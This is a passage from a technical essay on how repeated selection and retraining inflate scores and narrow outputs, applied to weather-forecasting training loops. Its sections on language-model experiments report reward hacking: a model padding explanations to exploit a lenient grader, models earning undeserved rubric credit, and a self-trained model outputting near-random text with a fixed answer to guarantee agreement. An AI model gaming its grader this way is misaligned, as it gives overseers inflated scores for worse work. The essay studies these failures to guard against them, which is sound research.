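where Q is its true quality (whatever the forecaster actually wants from it) and E is the error, meaning everything else that raises or lowers the score. In a rain forecast, some of E is luck, such as a cell that lands just above the threshold instead of just below it. The candidate with the highest score is usually better than average, but it has usually been lucky too.

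### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions such as how to develop an oil field. An analyst estimates the value of each option, and the company picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning each is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winning option's error (its estimate minus its true value) averages zero or more. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, because it won, and its true value is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error, which averages zero.

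If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. With three options, the figure is 0.85. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first reported this figure as 0.22, but published a correction (2007) after finding an error in their simulation.

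The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. BeamVQ's variants of a single forecast probably have many errors in common. These raise or lower all the scores together, so they don't affect which variant is chosen, but they remain in the label.

Candidates in a training loop differ in quality. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its quality, Q, and an error, E, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so if the loop picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates, the winner's score averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes an average of 1.09.

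More generally, if the error has standard deviation σ, the winner's average quality is 1.54 / √(1 + σ²) and its average error is σ² times as large:

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Quality | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

When the score is noisier, winners have higher scores but lower quality, so the winner's score is not a reliable measure of how good the label is. Selection still helps in every row, because a candidate picked at random would have an average quality of 0.

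Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, more strongly if the estimate is less reliable. With equal variances, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a loop would still train on the same label.

The ranking can change if some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 2.4 whose error has a standard deviation of 1.5 shrinks to 0.74, while a score of 1.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. This could matter for unusual storms, if the score is less reliable for them.

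### How far one choice shifts the forecasts

In work on language models, picking the highest-scoring of several random outputs is known as best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the probability that a given output y is the winner. Written for B candidates, it is

P_B(y) = F(y)ᴮ − F⁻(y)ᴮ

F(y) is the chance that one random candidate scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula works because the winner scores no higher than y only if all B candidates do.

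If ties are negligible, choosing the top-scoring of ten candidates multiplies the probability of each future by about 10u⁹, where u is the share of candidates that score below it. This factor is almost 10 for a future near the top of the ranking and about 0.02 for one in the middle. One round of selection can therefore make a future at most ten times as likely. If the generator produces a particular freak storm once in 10,000 attempts, that storm can make up at most one in 1,000 labels.

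The KL divergence summarises the whole shift in one number. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them:

KL = Σ P_B(y) log(P_B(y) / P₁(y)) ≤ log B − (B − 1)/B

P₁ is the original distribution. For ten candidates the bound is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. Several earlier papers treated the right-hand side as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates it generates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound using a different method. According to Beirami and colleagues, that method also covers continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

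They also show that the winner among B candidates outscores a fresh random candidate at most B/(B + 1) of the time, or 91% for ten candidates. In the example with equal variances, the winner has higher true quality only about 80% of the time.

This analysis assumes independent random draws, but BeamVQ decodes the ten nearest codebook entries, so the bound of 1.40 doesn't strictly apply. If we treat those ten variants as equally likely before selection, always choosing the best one gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30.

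### Choosing at every step

A search that selects at every step can apply far more selection pressure than a single choice among ten candidates. If a rollout has 12 steps, and each step adds an independent quality term and an independent error term to the score, each with a standard deviation of 1, then the total scores of random rollouts have a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9.

Generating ten complete rollouts and keeping the best gives an average total score of 1.54 × 4.9 = 7.5. Choosing the best of ten continuations at every step gives an average total of 12 × 2.18 = 26.1. That is 5.3 standard deviations above the average for a random rollout, and only about one random rollout in 20 million would score that high.

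The difference grows with the length of the forecast. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses a single choice at the end, where the inflation grows with the square root of the length, so the first quarter of the steps produces half of it. With a choice at every step, the inflation grows in proportion to the length.

KL divergences add up over the steps, so the bound rises from 1.40 for one step to 12 × 1.40 = 16.8 for all 12. A program that chose only once would need about 55 million complete rollouts to reach that bound.

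This calculation keeps only one sequence at each step. A real beam search keeps several, which are harder to analyse because they share parts of their history. It can also keep a sequence that scores lower now but reaches a higher total later. The calculation applies to SFP only if SFP's search runs over several time steps, which is unclear from the paper.

In this model, selecting at every step raises quality and error by 13.1 each. Extra selection pressure does no harm as long as the errors are random.

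### When higher scores mean worse forecasts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same point mathematically. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

when both have a mean of zero. This always rises with s. Random error wastes part of the gain but can't reverse it, so a fall in quality needs another explanation.

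The error may grow with the score. For example, searching for more intense forecasts can first correct a forecast storm that is too weak, then make it too strong. In a simple model where quality is s − s²/4 and s is the score in standard deviations, quality peaks at s = 2 and falls back to zero at s = 4.

The table compares this with random error that has the same variance as quality, for which expected quality is s/2. Its values are calculated from the average winning score in each case, assuming that the same formulas hold for a whole rollout.

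| How the forecast is chosen | Score | Quality with random error | Quality with growing error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Best of 10 at each of 12 steps | 5.33 | 2.67 | −1.77 |

With ten candidates, the score with the growing error looks like the better choice, but with the 12-step search it selects forecasts that are much worse than random ones. Good results under light selection are therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to use in a more intensive search.

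### Rare but enormous errors

Independent errors can still ruin selection if a few are very large. For example, a score might be exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, while numerical instability adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000 to the score of the remaining one.

With ten candidates, there is a 1% chance of such a glitch, so the winner's average quality falls only from 1.54 to 1.52. With 1,000, a glitch wins 63% of the time and the winner's average quality is 1.19, lower than the 2.27 from choosing among 100. With 10,000, a glitch almost always wins, so the winner is no better on average than a random candidate. FourCastNet's numerically unstable cyclone forecasts could act as such glitches.

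Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs that reach the required score falls back to the average for all outputs as that score rises. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected quality keeps rising without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

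A limit on the KL divergence doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure. A model can add ten to its average reward by producing an output with a reward of a million once in every 100,000 attempts, without otherwise changing its behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, the average can rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

They then tested two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by predicting human preferences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. For one of the reward models, they also searched directly for text with an extreme score. A language model that gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its answers would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee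 a good result.

Most of the scores in BeamVQ and SFP have an upper limit. CSI can't exceed 1, and no velocity field can do better than zero divergence. Heavy tails are therefore not the main worry for these scores, because no glitch can earn an enormous reward, but error can still grow as the score rises.

### Curves measured on language models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. The main obstacle is the cost of having people judge the true quality of a huge number of answers. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth.

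Gao and colleagues used the gold model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score:

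- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In the best-of-n formula, α sets the initial rate of gain and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

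Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which the proxy scored less reliably. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

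Choosing one of ten candidates gives d = 1.2, and choosing one of 60,000 gives 3.2. The 12-step search would be at about 4.1, beyond the range they tested for best-of-n. This comparison is only suggestive, because they found that different methods can over-optimise by different amounts at the same KL divergence, and they list beam search among the methods still to be studied.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model to give explicit scores. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

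Selecting the extremes can also work well. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) generated 64 answers to each question, ranked them with an earlier reward model, and trained a new reward model on the best and worst. This improved the new model about as much as a similar amount of human feedback. They also prove that if the earlier model's predicted preferences are never wrong by more than ε, such a pair is in the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε when the number of answers is very large.

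This result may not carry over to BeamVQ or SFP, for two reasons. First, the assumption covers every possible pair of answers, including the strangest ones, which is where Gao and colleagues think their proxies failed. Second, the method only needs the better answer to beat the worse one, whereas a forecasting model learns to copy the winner, so the winner has to be a good forecast and not just the best of a bad set.

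### Measurements from 2026

More recent experiments use stronger checks on quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A language-model grader gave credit for each checklist item an answer satisfied. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers against the same items, but their grades were not used in training.

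With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, a growing share of the newly earned credit was undeserved. The share that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score under the weak grader showed the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. It peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger grader, the score was still improving at the end.

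Better grading didn't fix the gaps in the checklists. In the medical run with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding mistakes or unwanted content. CSI has a similar weakness, because adding doubtful cells to a rain warning can raise the score.

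The reference models could share some of the graders' blind spots. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A language model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every minimal set of features that justifies each decision.

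Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained it for 150 steps with different graders, some of them twice:

| Grader | True reward after training |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
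| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The grader that ignored irrelevant features could be exploited. In the first of its two runs, it scored the trained model at 0.940 on new cases, while the true reward was 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, for example by naming eight features when three determined the decision.

The grader with a missing rule did little harm, even though its scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end. It still ranked explanations almost correctly, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking. A forecasting loop that trains on the top-scoring candidate depends entirely on the ranking.

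Random errors did more damage than the simple model of selection predicts. In that model, random error never makes the winner worse than a random candidate, but at error rates of 15% and above, the true reward fell below its starting value. This may be because training takes many noisy steps instead of making one choice, and those steps can undo what the trained model had already learned. Misreading 15% of features also affects about 80% of explanations, since each request has ten features.

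Random errors were easier to notice because the noisy graders gave low scores, while the grader that ignored padding gave near-perfect ones.

In ten further runs with different software and models, training on the grader that ignored padding always gave a lower true reward than exact training. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and in three runs it was within two standard errors of zero. None of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested explains why the gap was smaller in these runs.

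### The missing curve for forecasts

All these curves come from language models, and no comparable curve appears to have been published for BeamVQ, SFP or a similar forecasting loop. The nearest result comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared SFP's performance and computing time at different beam widths. They chose a width of ten because it gave near-optimal accuracy in a manageable computing time. This suggests that ten candidates weren't far too many, but they didn't track the reward against a separate measure of forecast quality as selection became stronger.

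The language-model constants can't fill this gap, because the scores are too different. A program calculates CSI exactly from the radar data, so its flaws are closer to those of an incomplete checklist than to those of a grader that marks an answer wrongly. A physical check such as divergence is more like the grader that ignored padding, because it tests for a property that good forecasts need but useless ones can also have.

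Forecasters could measure the curve more easily than Gao and colleagues did, because they can score predictions against archived outcomes instead of using a gold reward model.

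## Repeated retraining: how errors accumulate and forecasts narrow

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten predictions can make any predicted future at most ten times as likely as it was before. A training loop repeats this selection, and each round starts from a model already trained on the predictions chosen earlier, so after three rounds the limit is a factor of 1,000.

### Three rounds of best-of-ten

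Suppose the scores of a model's forecasts are normally distributed. In each round, a program generates ten forecasts per input, keeps the one with the highest score, discards all older training data and fits a new normal distribution to the winners. The winners average 1.54 standard deviations above the old mean, and their spread is 0.587 times the old spread. Each round therefore gains only 0.587 times as much as the one before, and the total gain is

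1.539 × (1 + 0.587 + 0.587² + …) = 1.539 / (1 − 0.5868) ≈ 3.72

The mean stops 3.72 starting deviations from where it began. By then the scores have almost no spread left.

Whether the forecasts get better depends on what the score rewards. Let the score be q + e and the true value be q − e²/2. For example, q could measure how well a forecast places a storm, and e how far the storm's intensity is above or below the most realistic level. The score rises with intensity, but the true value falls if the storm is too strong or too weak. At the start, q and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Selection then raises both means equally, because the score gives q and e equal weight.

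| Round | Spread of scores, relative to the start | Score of the mean forecast | True value of the mean forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 3.45 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4.20 | −0.11 |
| Limit | 0 | 5.27 | −0.83 |

The true value peaks at a score of 2, so the first round already goes slightly past the peak. Averaging the true value over all the forecasts, instead of calculating it at the mean forecast, gives −0.50, 0.16, −0.04 and −0.37. These values also rise and then fall, but they don't drop below the starting value until the fourth round.

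How fast the scores rise and their spread narrows depends on how the model learns from the winners. If it copied their distribution exactly, three rounds of best-of-ten selection would be equivalent to picking the best of 1,000 original candidates. The scores would then average 3.24 original standard deviations above the original mean and keep 35% of their original spread, compared with 2.97 and 20% for the normal fit.

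### Where the loop ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads in general. In their model, a generator produces K independent candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is the reward. The next generator trains only on the picks. BeamVQ and SFP always take the top candidate, and this rule comes close to doing the same when r is multiplied by a very large number.

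With many candidates, one round changes the probability p of each future x to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's output. After t rounds, the original probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(t·r(x)). If the reward is CSI, and two equally likely futures score 1 and 0.5, ten rounds make the better one 148 times as likely as the other.

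For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues proved that

Eₜ₊₁[e^r] ≥ Eₜ[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Varₜ(e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The average keeps rising as long as the candidates' rewards differ, so the variance must eventually vanish. The model converges to the part of its starting distribution that has the highest reward, and futures within that part keep their original relative probabilities.

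The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The reward function stays the same in every round.
- The reward has an upper limit, and the starting model gives some probability to futures that reach it.
- Each new model fits the distribution of the winners perfectly.
- No real data enters the loop.

The assumption of a perfect fit is the least realistic, because a network trained on a finite sample adds its own errors. The normal example does not meet the assumption of an upper limit, and its mean stops rising only because refitting shrinks the spread.

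The loop loses less diversity when more forecasts share the top score. For example, if only town A has rain, CSI with a threshold of 5 mm/h gives the same score to forecasts of 6, 10 and 60 mm/h there. The loop would keep all three in their original proportions, including the unrealistic 60 mm/h, but would lose the forecasts that put the rain elsewhere.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images with their model and retrained it on 2,500 of them selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. The classes' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes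 than others. A forecasting score could have a similar effect if it is easier to score well on one type of storm than on others.

The theorem concerns the reward used for selection, which may differ from what the forecaster wants. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends it to a mixture of honest users and malicious ones who select by a different reward. The honest users' average reward is still guaranteed to rise if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's output, but not if they are negatively correlated. In the worked example above, the score and the true value start out positively correlated, but the correlation turns negative after one round, once the average e has passed 1. A score that is a good guide to the original model's forecasts can therefore become misleading after retraining.

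### Ensembles and warnings

Suppose a calibrated ensemble forecasts a peak gust of 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and the weather service issues warnings for gusts of 30 m/s or more. The chance of such a gust is 2.3%, and an ensemble of 50 independent members has at least one member above the threshold 68% of the time.

If a round of selection shrinks the spread to 0.587 times its previous value without moving the mean, the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold falls to 0.03%. A 50-member ensemble then has at least one member above the threshold only 1.6% of the time, so forecasters would usually see no sign of the danger.

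If the score rewards strong wind, the ensemble narrows in the same way, but its mean also rises. The forecast chance of a storm rises from 2.3% to 22% after one round of retraining, 90% after two and almost 100% after three. The weather hasn't changed in either case, but the ensemble has become too confident. Depending on the score, it either misses storms or predicts storms that don't occur.

A point forecast contains no probabilities, so a loop that trains a model to make one can't distort them directly. If its forecasts narrowed, the variants that the loop generates from each forecast would become more alike, or the model would predict similar storms for inputs that should lead to different ones. An ensemble built from those variants, like the one in the SFP experiments, would then have too little spread.

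### Model collapse without selection

Retraining can also narrow a model's forecasts when nobody selects the outputs it trains on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularised the term model collapse for the loss of diversity and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on generated data. Ott (2025), in the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, describes an early stage in which models underrepresent rare patterns while their average performance looks stable. This would be dangerous for weather warnings because the rare patterns include severe storms.

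In the simplest case, a program repeatedly fits a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit. Sampling error makes the variance too large in some rounds and too small in others. These errors multiply, so the typical variance shrinks even though the average variance stays the same. With 100 samples per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% a round, reaching 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. One round of best-of-ten selection reduces the variance to 34%, so selection can narrow a model about as much in one round as sampling error does in 100.

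This result assumes that each round's data replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that data usually accumulates instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. They then generated a new collection of the same size from each model and trained the next model from scratch. For every model size they tried, the error on test stories rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

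The accumulating models also had more training data, which might have explained the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the other models equally large sets of purely generated stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data matters.

Their proof for linear regression shows why. When new data replaces the old, each round adds about the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, the i-th round's data is only about 1/i of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

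The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, even if it ends up worse than a model trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to earlier work in which accumulating generated data kept the error bounded but left the model worse than one trained only on real data.

The results for images were also weaker than those for text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which are related to the network BeamVQ uses to generate variants, on 200,000 photographs of faces. The output collapsed to essentially one face when newly generated images replaced the earlier data. When they were added to the earlier data instead, the error rose slowly, and the faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost smaller details such as glasses. A rain model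 that failed this way might keep the broad storm system but lose its individual cells.

### Accumulating selected data

None of these experiments filtered the generated data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, found that selection can undo the benefit of accumulating data. They compared two loops that repeatedly fit a normal distribution to all the data so far, including the original real data. Without selection, the expected variance settles at a fixed share of its starting value, about 99% for 200 samples per round. If the loop instead keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero.

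The real data stays in the training set, but its share falls towards zero as selected data accumulates. The variance decays roughly as t^−ψ, where t is the number of rounds and ψ depends on how strongly selection narrows the samples. The decay is fast at first and slow later, so a few rounds can remove much of the diversity without causing complete collapse.

The 2024 version of BeamVQ resembles this case because selected pseudo-labels accumulate alongside the observations. Under its pseudocode, they could make up half the training set after one round and 97% after 32. The comparison is inexact because Qiao and colleagues study one fixed target, while BeamVQ searches separately for each input. If the score uses the observation, the target also depends on where the storm actually went.

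SFP has no observations in its policy loss, so it corresponds to full replacement. The 2025 version of BeamVQ uses the observation in every update, so it should be the safest of the three, provided that the gradient of the observation term reaches the forecasting model.

### How much real data is enough

Ferbach and colleagues also studied a loop that mixes real data into every round. If λ is the ratio of selected data to real data, and λ is less than 1/(K − 1), then

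KL(pₜ ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

in every round, where p_ref is the distribution of the real data and the loop's starting point. The average of e^r also stays above its starting value, so the model can improve on the reward without moving far from the data.

With ten candidates, the condition limits selected data to less than 10% of the training set. If selected data makes up 5.3%, the bound on the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. BeamVQ's 2024 training set could exceed the limit in the first round of self-training. The loop could still be stable, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the image experiment that rewarded confidence, training on two parts real data to one part selected data kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

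Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derived a similar result for loops without selection. If a constant share α of each round's training data is real, the part of their error bound that comes from drift between rounds is proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)ⁱ) / α

after i rounds. Without real data this equals i, so it would be 32 after 32 rounds. With 10% real data it would be 9.7, and it could never exceed 10. With half real data it could never exceed 2. A fixed share of observations is therefore safer than a fixed number of them that makes up less and less of the training set.

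Weather services could also add new observations in every round of retraining, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists among the main remedies for collapse. Radar supplies them every few minutes. But real data can't fully correct a bad score, because it limits how far the model moves while the score still determines the direction. Wei and Zhang found that when the reward used for selection conflicts with the true one, their guarantee of improvement fails even if real data is mixed in.

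### Confirmation bias

In pseudo-labelling, confirmation bias means that a model learns its own mistakes and then repeats them with more confidence. In the running example, the storm hit town A, but (1, 9) ranked highest under a score that didn't use the observation. Training on that label moves the model's forecast towards B. The 2024 version of BeamVQ builds its next candidates around the model's own forecast, so they will probably contain more storms over B and fewer over A. Eventually, there might be no candidates with a storm over A, and then even a good score would not help.

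BeamVQ never removes the old labels. If all 32 rounds add (1, 9), the average of the targets for this input moves from (10, 0) to (1.3, 8.7). If the score starts working after ten rounds and the other 22 add (9, 2), the average is still (6.6, 4.1), so the ten early mistakes leave about 4 mm/h of rain over the wrong town. But keeping old labels also helps to slow the narrowing, because they came from a more varied model.

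SFP's frozen simulator limits this drift, but retraining doesn't correct the simulator's own errors. If the simulator always moves a certain kind of storm too slowly, the labels for that kind of storm will contain the same error in every round. The agent can also learn to send codes unlike those the decoder received in training, and the decoder's output is less reliable for such codes.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of changing and frozen label sources, though for mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label, and each solution that agreed with it earned a reward of 1.

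At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as the original model. On the largest and hardest of the three training sets, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees agreement.

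Shafayat and colleagues then trained the model on fixed majority answers from the original model. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. This supports the idea that SFP's frozen simulator helps prevent runaway feedback, but the comparison is imperfect because their labels couldn't change as the model changed, whereas SFP's agent can still change the candidates by changing its codes.

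Rewarding agreement within a forecast ensemble would be similarly risky, because the members could agree perfectly by all predicting the same weather every day.

### Fresh labels and automatic filters

Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to keep the score accurate as the model changes. After each round of training, people compare the model's latest answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced the human judges with a larger reward model. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and supplied new preferences for 1,000 instructions per round.

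In the first round, the larger model's score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large divergences. Combining the preferences from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted each round from the original language model and trained it with the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. BeamVQ and SFP continue from their latest parameters. Restarting them from a forecasting model trained only on observations would take more computation but would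 remove damage from earlier rounds.

Filtering without new human judgements worked less well in a test on programming. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds, with 5,000 programs per round. In some runs, a fixed external check accepted or rejected the programs, for example by testing whether they compiled. In others, the model reviewed its own work. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark, using the better filter of each kind:

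| Model | Start | No filter | External check | Self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting score. These results don't clearly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training needs external checks instead of self-review. Self-review did better for three of the four models, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter on another benchmark, MBPP+. The main results also don't include models retrained on the same amount of human-written code, so some of the decline could come from the retraining procedure.

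The case against self-review is stronger in theory. Song and colleagues prove that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, filtering has no effect. Their clearest example came close to this, and the model's approval of its own programs rose as the programs became less correct.

The external checks had a different weakness, because they could accept a program that ran successfully but solved the wrong problem. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compilation check raised the fifth-round share of accepted programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, but the model kept only 23% of its original score on the basic HumanEval benchmark. Neither kind of filter tested whether the programs gave the right answers, in the way that observations test forecasts.

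### A loop that kept improving

*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SILVR, a training loop that improved robot performance over several rounds. A model generates a video of a robot completing a task, and a second network turns the video into movements. The robot carries them out, and the video model trains on recordings of the successful attempts. The researchers started with demonstrations of eight simulated tasks and tested SILVR on 12 others, collecting 30 attempts per task in each round.

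Over four rounds, the average success rate rose from 14.7% to 27.7%, 33.5%, 43.5% and then 44.2%. Luo and colleagues also replaced the exact test of success with the judgement of a vision-language model, which makes mistakes. The success rate still rose in every round, from 17.0% to 38.4%.

SILVR trains on recordings of what happened in the environment, while BeamVQ and SFP train on generated futures. If SILVR's video model generates a video of a drawer opening in an impossible way, the robot's attempt will probably fail, and the generated video never becomes training data. Even if the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt, the recording still shows possible movements. A forecasting loop can't gain new information this way, and its closest equivalent to such a recording is the observation already in the archive.

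Narrowing also does less harm in robot planning than in forecasting. A robot needs only one reliable way to open a drawer, so a planner that always chooses the same one can be excellent. A forecaster has to keep every plausible future in proportion to its probability. The success rates therefore show that repeated selection can improve performance, but not whether SILVR kept its variety.

### Selection by several preferences

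Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that a retraining loop can keep some variety without real data if it selects outputs by more than one reward. In their model, each choice uses one reward with probability w and another with probability 1 − w. Under certain conditions, the output converges to a mixture of two groups, one scoring close to the maximum on each reward. If the groups are far enough apart, their shares approach w and 1 − w.

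For both groups to be guaranteed to survive, the starting model must be able to produce both, output outside them must lose out in every round, and each reward must clearly prefer its own group. Falahati and colleagues use a leakage factor κ to measure how far a reward also supports the other group, and κ shrinks as the gap between the groups' rewards grows. The guarantee holds if w is between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, so it does not cover a preference that selection uses too rarely.

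They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards for different classes and measured the entropy of the output, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. With one reward, entropy fell to 0.03. With two equally frequent rewards it was 1.10, and with five it was 1.69. But when selection used one of two rewards only 30% of the time, entropy was 0.04, so the rarer preference had almost no effect on the mix of classes.

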